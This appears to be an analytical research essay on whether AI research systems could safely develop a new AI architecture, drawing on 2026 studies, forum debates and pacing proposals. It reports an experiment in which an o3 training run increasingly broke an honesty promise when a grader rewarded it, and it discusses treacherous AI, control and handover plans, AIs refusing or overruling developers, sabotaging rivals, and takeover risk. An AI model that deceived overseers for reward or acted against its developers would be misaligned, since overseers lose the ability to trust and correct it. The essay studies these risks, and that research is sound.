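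The human experts' submissions didn't include any inventions either. They tuned known methods in 20% of cases, combined them in 72% and modified them in 8%. So the test gives no evidence that humans are more inventive than the models, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that real frontier research uses far more computing power. That difference matters less for Byrnes's question than for most, because he expects the new design to come from people experimenting with small models.

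AIs have produced some new ideas elsewhere. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in computer science, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published in October 2026. One assumption was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known methods took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers assumed the exponent could not be lowered. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. The other assumption was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

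The new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, before counting any overheads. But the result is relevant to Byrnes's argument, which is about an undiscovered algorithm, because an AI found a kind of algorithm that many experts had assumed didn't exist.

Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

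Byrnes had used the hypothesis to show that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time because it is hard. It is still a good example, since the proof took 167 years, but people found that proof only with the help of an AI that did much of the work. That makes it more likely that someone will find the brain-like algorithm soon, if it exists, and that a language model will have a large part in finding it.

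### Checkable discoveries and uncheckable safety

In all these successes, a test could show whether an answer was right. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found some sign of this gap in a variant of TasteVal where they didn't tell the models how the work would be scored. The compute multiplier roughly halved, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

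Byrnes also observed in mid-2026, before the Riemann proof, that mathematicians could understand the proofs AIs had found by then using concepts they already had or could learn from human-written textbooks. He contrasted this with the growth of number theory over 200 years, in which mathematicians built whole new ways of thinking. Nobody has yet shown that language models can develop such new ways of thinking without people.

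Once a new learning algorithm works, researchers can check it by running it and seeing that it learns. Before that, there may be little to measure. If Byrnes is right that most of the work comes before the design does anything useful, early versions will score worse than language models on every benchmark, and a researcher will have to make open-ended judgments about which failures are promising. But AIs can now run enough experiments to try a great many unpromising ideas.

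Work on aligning the new design is much harder to check than work on inventing it. A reward function that makes an AI kind and one that only makes it act kind could produce the same test results until the AI can gain by dropping the act. So if AI keeps improving faster on work that is easy to check, language models may learn to invent the new design well before they learn to make it safe.

In the earlier formula, this means *q* rises faster than *s*. Suppose *q* goes from 0.1 to 0.6, while *s* is only 0.3 and *u*, the chance that a shift goes safely if the first AI researchers are misaligned, is 0.2. The benefit of aligning those researchers, *q* × (*s* − *u*), rises from 1 percentage point to 6. If the shift also has a 20% chance of going safely when anyone else carries it out, the total chance of a safe shift is only 26%. The evidence from 2026 therefore strengthens the weak conclusion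 against Byrnes, because it makes his "research tool" answer less likely to be right, but it adds little support for the strong conclusion, because it has little bearing on his other answer.

### Does more reinforcement learning make language models less nice?

Byrnes also worries that language models capable of doing this research may not be as benign as the ones he finds reassuring. He imagines dividing a model's behaviour into three parts: sincerely nice, treacherous (nice only until an opportunity comes along), and erratic. Pre-training produces plenty of sincere niceness and erratic behaviour, but little treachery. Training on human feedback removes most of the erratic behaviour but can't distinguish sincere niceness from the treacherous kind, so both grow in proportion. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which he expects to increase the treacherous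 share.

Byrnes presents this as a dilemma in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Either language models keep getting most of their ability from imitation and never go far beyond human knowledge, or someone finds a way to train them on results until they do, and they lose what made them nice. In a comment there, he asks whether millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years could develop new sciences, as humanity has. He thinks they would have to update themselves with what they discovered, and would need a rule for deciding which ideas to keep. After enough updates, he argues, their behaviour would come mostly from that rule and hardly at all from human text.

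One commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each round of learning replaces 5% of what shapes a model's behaviour. Without this training, about 8% of the original human influence is left after 50 rounds. If a fifth of every round is character training, the human-derived share is about 26% at that point and never falls below 20%. It is unclear whether 20% would be enough, since a model could learn to be kind in the situations that character training covers and ruthless elsewhere.

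Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AIs. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model whose goal is to score well will behave just like one whose goal is to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

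They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AIs responded, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example. The researchers then calculated

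how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader prefers it − how often it shows it when the grader prefers the opposite

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified that party every time in short coding tasks.

They then applied it to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

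| Stage of training | If the grader rewards finishing the task | If the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar trend, on average, in 14 coding tests about neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In the later stages, the model sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed relatively little. In a separate experiment, training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

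These results partly support Byrnes's claim. As he predicts, more reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. But when the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one did, so the results don't show a general loss of honesty. The early figures are also hard to interpret, because both sets of documents made the early model much more honest than it had been. The researchers suspect that merely reading so much about honesty had this effect.

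The experiment also doesn't show the callous indifference that Byrnes expects from a brain-like AI. A model can care about its grader's opinion and still have other reasons for behaving well. Højmark and colleagues also stress that the tendency depends on the situation, and they mostly studied coding, where reinforcement learning is especially heavy.

The missing safety training matters most for the larger argument. Developers normally add it before they release a model or trust it with research, so running the same test on finished models would show how much the training helps. The training might make honesty one of a model's goals, or it might only teach the model that graders usually reward honesty. Both kinds of model would behave alike on most tasks, but the second would be a poor choice to align a brain-like AI. Nobody can reliably grade that work, so the model would learn to produce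 whatever its graders found convincing.

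## Rival developers: successors built by people or AIs that are not aligned

Suppose safety training makes the first AI research systems honest, and they report that they need two years to learn how to align a brain-like AI. If another company builds one after one year, the systems' honesty won't have helped much. According to Premise 4, they will have enough time, but that depends largely on people and AIs they don't control.

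In an online discussion about whether ordinary training methods can align language models, one commenter thought they probably could, at least well enough to avoid extinction. But the commenter thought this had almost no bearing on what happens when those models or their successors develop other kinds of AI. On this view, aligning the first systems lowers the long-run risk only if they also set up reliable limits on what anyone builds next. Someone replied that people would presumably choose language models because they were safe, and that the models would refuse to build unsafe successors for the same reason. The answer was that nothing in the way humanity develops AI ensures this. Language models may be safe because they imitate people, and other lines of research don't have that advantage.

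The long-run chance of avoiding a catastrophically misaligned AI depends on whether the yearly risk that someone builds one keeps falling. To illustrate with invented numbers, if that risk stays at 5%, the chance of avoiding such an AI is 60% over ten years but only 8% over 50. If aligned AIs cut the yearly risk to 2.5% and it stays there, the 50-year figure is 28%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 5% and halves every decade, the chance of avoiding such an AI never falls below 36%, however long the period.

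The commenter's "only if" is a little too strong, because aligned AIs could also help by building defences or by giving rivals safety methods practical enough to use. But the commenter saw no sign that language models would be much better able than people to delay dangerous research, except that they think faster.

An unsafe successor could come from a competing company or state. It could also come from the leading company, if managers put most of their AI labour into capabilities, or if the company's AIs follow orders to build a system they can't align.

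### How quickly a lead wears away

A leading company usually has more computing power than its rivals, but better algorithms reduce how much anyone needs to build a model of a given ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models tested on different ones. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that only the leader can afford to train today would cost about a sixth as much in a year and a thirty-sixth as much in two.

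If the leader has *R* times as much computing power as a rival, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the rival can match the leader's current model after

12 × log *R* ÷ log *g* months

This assumes that the rival learns of the improvements or finds equally good ones, and that its own computing power doesn't grow.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival has half the leader's computing power | Rival has a tenth | Rival has a hundredth |
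| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The lowest rate comes from an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The two highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimated how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025. This is the right kind of estimate for lead time, which depends on how fast rivals can catch up. But a critic pointed out that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. A rival would gain less on a leader whose algorithms were already efficient.

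Leading developers now seem to train their models fairly efficiently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. He thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in ability. A rival that learned Anthropic's methods would therefore need less computing power than outsiders had assumed. But finding those methods independently takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

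There are other reasons to treat the table with caution. Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power might get little from such a technique. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two common estimates of training efficiency are misleading, and that the falling cost of running models comes mostly from training small models to copy larger ones. A rival can't copy a model this way if the model's developer never lets outsiders use it.

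The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, are some months behind the best closed ones. That leaves a leading developer little time to align a new kind of AI. The leader's restraint also protects the world from a given level of ability only briefly, because open-weight models soon reach that level and nobody can recall or monitor every copy.

Secrecy can slow this down. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast the leader is moving. If rivals' AIs start speeding up their research, a lead shrinks even without leaks. A company that is six months behind at its old pace is only three months behind if its pace doubles.

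All of this measures a lead in building language models, and that lead may not carry over to a new design. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI would need very little computing power, the leader's data centres would give it almost no protection against a small team with the right idea.

### How companies divide their AI workers

A company can keep its lead and still not use it for safety. One critic of the plan for automated alignment research observes that AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. The critic expects companies to divide their AI workers the same way. When the first company has human-level AI, the second will be at most a few months behind, so the first will still say it can't risk slowing down.

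Companies could reply that today's models are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when that is no longer true. The critic would find this easier to believe if the companies were already putting safety first.

Another reply is that the share might not have to rise. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, its alignment workforce becomes more capable as the problem becomes harder. Extra thinking may also help alignment more than capabilities, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect. As a simple model, suppose progress in a field is proportional to

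*L*ᵃ × *C*¹⁻ᵃ

where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power and *a* is the importance of labour. If AIs multiply labour by 100 while computing power stays the same, a field with *a* = 0.7 speeds up 25 times and a field with *a* = 0.4 speeds up about six times. If alignment is the first kind of field and capabilities research the second, alignment gains ground without a larger share.

But this assumes that AIs can do all the work. If checking results was a quarter of the original work, and people still have to spend as much time on it, then even a 25-times speedup in everything else makes alignment research as a whole only 3.6 times faster, and capabilities research pulls ahead. This reply is therefore weakest for work that is hard to check, and a larger share of AI workers would do little to fix that.

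A rule could still change how companies divide their computing power. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work as safety, so the definition is deliberately broad, even if it covers some harmless work, to avoid missing work that speeds up AI. Companies could use the rest of their computing power for safety research or to serve customers, so a cap wouldn't guarantee more safety research.

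Regulators would need to know where the computing power goes. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AIs, and how well people oversee what those AIs do.

The cap has a weakness that matters especially for an architecture shift. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That is sensible for language models, but it could exempt a small experiment with a new design when the cap is most needed.

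### AIs that build what they are told to

Premise 3 is that AIs will hold back if they recognise that they can't align a successor. Several commenters on another essay disagreed about whether a company would let them.

One commenter thought that language models that really cared about humanity's future could notice they had no good plan for aligning superintelligence and decide not to build it. The problem would then lie with whatever process was pushing for superintelligence regardless of the consequences. Another commenter replied that if a future Claude model refused to work for Anthropic for this reason, Anthropic would retrain it. The commenter thought it more likely that the model would never refuse, because so much of its training rewards it for writing code and working effectively, and expected each generation to keep writing code for Anthropic right up to a disaster.

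The first commenter answered that such training might not last. An AI with almost any goals has a reason not to build a more powerful system that won't share them, so as AIs gain influence they may stop following orders to build one. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI able to overrule its developer could prevent one disaster but might also use its influence for its own ends.

A third commenter suggested that companies would train away outright refusal, but that customers would pay for AIs that make fewer mistakes. If someone asked an AI with better judgement whether to keep working towards superintelligence, it might still advise against it unless they were willing to take a large risk or couldn't find a way to stop. If many AIs gave the same advice, people might start to believe it, and the AIs might also suggest better ways to coordinate.

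This fits Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal better than refusal does, since they want AIs to remain corrigible. A corrigible AI can warn its developer and argue for a delay, but it should not secretly sabotage the work if the developer goes ahead. People then decide whether to hold back, and a company under pressure from rivals may be the least likely to do so. Advice from AIs would have more influence if governments and rival companies could hear it too.

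### When careless builders have an advantage

Competition could also affect which AIs design later generations. One essay gives at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping AIs' values indefinitely. Many researchers expect it to stop doing so, because advanced AIs should be able to build successors that share their values exactly. Whoever had influence first could then keep it.

The essay questions whether copying values will be easy. If aligning a successor is hard, an AI that cares what its successors want must spend time and resources on it. An AI that is happy for any successor to have power can skip that work and try riskier designs. AIs like this may therefore grow faster, even if nobody sets out to build them.

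Suppose careful AIs begin with 99% of all resources and double them every year, while careless ones begin with 1% and multiply theirs by 2.5. The careless AIs would overtake after about 21 years. If better alignment methods allowed the careful AIs to multiply their resources by 2.4, it would take about 113 years. Making successors easier to align therefore delays the overtaking even when careful AIs still grow more slowly.

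A careful AI could act like its careless rivals for a while and return to its values once it had won, but only if it could easily make sure that its later versions still had those values, which is the original difficulty.

Human societies provide weak evidence that strict control over values has drawbacks, since the most powerful ones today are not those that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing. But a lineage that took no care over its successors' values would soon have descendants quite unlike itself. The essay therefore predicts that competition will favour some care, though less than the maximum.

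Rival developers threaten plans in which aligned AIs compete freely with all others while preserving human values through repeated redesigns. The threat is smaller if the careful AIs use their early majority to set rules for everyone. The essay replies that competition could continue inside any single ruling system. That is a more distant problem, though, than an unsafe successor in the next few years.

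### A plan for spending the lead

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, a supplement to AI 2040, addresses the situation in which a responsible company leads by one to 12 months and no government has stopped the race. They divide the period into four phases:

1. *Preparation* lasts until AI roughly triples the speed at which research labour advances AI.
2. *Mitigation and elicitation* begins when AIs are capable enough for scheming to be a serious worry, but also useful enough to speed up safety research considerably. The company tries to keep them under control and get their best work.
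3. *The pause* in general ability begins when AIs reach the minimum needed for handover, and takes up most of the remaining lead.
4. *After handover*, the AIs manage the situation and use the time that is left.

The company pauses late because more capable AIs can do more safety research in each month of the pause. But it must keep control of them until the pause, and it may want to pause earlier if its control methods are failing or if it has an unusually large lead. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a case where security is poor and China advances mainly by stealing American models and algorithms. Slowing down early would then put the leader at almost no disadvantage, because its rival would slow down too.

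Suppose the company leads by six months and pauses for five. That leaves a lead of one month, which is the example Greenblatt and Stastny use when they estimate that the AIs would probably succeed. If a new architecture needs four months of safety work, the AIs have to gain another three months or do without the new design. Pausing for only two months would leave enough time for that work, but the AIs would be less trustworthy at handover. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that nobody will know in advance how best to divide the time.

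According to Redwood Research, the aligned AIs can gain time for safety work gradually, as long as they gain it as fast as the work uses it up. But staying slightly ahead of rivals may not be enough, especially if attack is easier than defence.

The roadmap sketches several ways for the AIs to stop depending on their lead:

- If aligning successors becomes cheap, the leader can give the method to everyone, and rivals will have little reason not to use it.
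- If it stays expensive, rivals in a hurry will ignore the method. The leader might then try to outrace them, but a competitor that spends nothing on safety could catch up.
- Governments could stop unsafe projects or require everyone to use the expensive method. AIs could help by designing ways to check that all sides are complying.
- The leader could sabotage its rivals, for example by hacking them.

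Sabotage might gain time, but it would give a company and its AIs a great deal of unchecked power. AI 2040 warns that even if a company aligns its AIs, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Aligned AIs would do little to protect everyone else if they were aligned with people who wanted to take over.

A responsible leader could also stop, let itself be overtaken and give its safety research to whoever gets ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but they think it is very unlikely to happen and that rivals might not use the research well. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues against the view that a careful company must stop even if everyone else carries on. He would rather careful companies coordinate, so that they can use their joint lead over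 the nearest careless company to work on safety. If the leader is a week ahead of a second careful company, which is six months ahead of everyone else, the leader can spend only about a week on safety by acting alone, but the two can spend six months if they stop together.

### Plan A

Relying on one company's lead is a fallback. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends an international agreement called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the current race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

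Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time, because neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. The deal prohibits rapid progress through automated AI research. Developers publish their training methods, architectures and safety techniques, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal began, so each gains less by breaking it.

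The transparency could be very valuable during an architecture shift because researchers everywhere could examine a new design before anyone scaled it up, and a safety method that one company found would be available to all. Premise 4 would no longer depend on the most careful company also being the fastest.

But transparency also helps unmonitored projects learn how to build advanced AI. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worries that Kaplan's figures undermine the plan, which assumes that inspectors will be watching every group of chips large enough to use the published methods. As a rough calculation, about 32,000 data-centre chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same result would need about 5,300 chips a year later and 900 the year after that, which would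 be much easier to hide. A reply noted that Kaplan's figure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the strongest ones may well have used more.

A secret project might also be working on a brain-like design. When a reader raised this possibility in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another person replied that sudden architecture improvements that work with far less computing power than frontier systems use seem to be rare. They would worry more if they had reason to expect Plan A to put much more effort into finding such designs. The point about the historical rate is fair, but ten extra years would give small teams more time to look, and AIs already available when the deal began might provide cheaper research labour.

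Even so, the risk could differ greatly between plans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his version of Plan A and 75% if companies made almost no dedicated effort to prevent one. These are personal judgements, but most of the difference comes from what people do with AI systems and how much time they have, and the estimates don't assume that alignment is easier in one case than in the other. He still advised people to work mainly on plans for companies with a modest lead or a small internal safety team, because he didn't expect the best plan to be the most likely one.

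### What companies and lawmakers did in 2026

The leading companies moved some way towards this in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that on 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development. But these endorsements aren't binding, and Connor Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

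In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

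A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four, which would give people more time to examine each successor. A company that waits alone loses part of its lead, and six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. A law that made all American companies wait would leave their order unchanged but would still shrink their lead over companies elsewhere. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

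Amodei's other principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also points out that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, it encourages others to race too.

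Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December.

| Proposal | What it would add | How much time it might create |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the regulator blocks a model |
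| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Some, but a company might already have used the model internally to design its successor |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Potentially the most, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027, so the Act's limits might take effect after the first AI researchers exist. The politics may soon change, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

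Companies are also discussing limits they could adopt without waiting for a law. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

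Pre-training loss would be an even worse measure of a system that isn't a language model. A brain-like AI that never learned to predict text would have no pre-training loss to compare, so its developer could technically comply with an agreement based on that loss while building something far more capable. A limit meant to survive an architecture shift would have to depend on what a system can do, including how much it speeds up AI research, and inspectors would have to apply it to designs that nobody had yet thought to measure.
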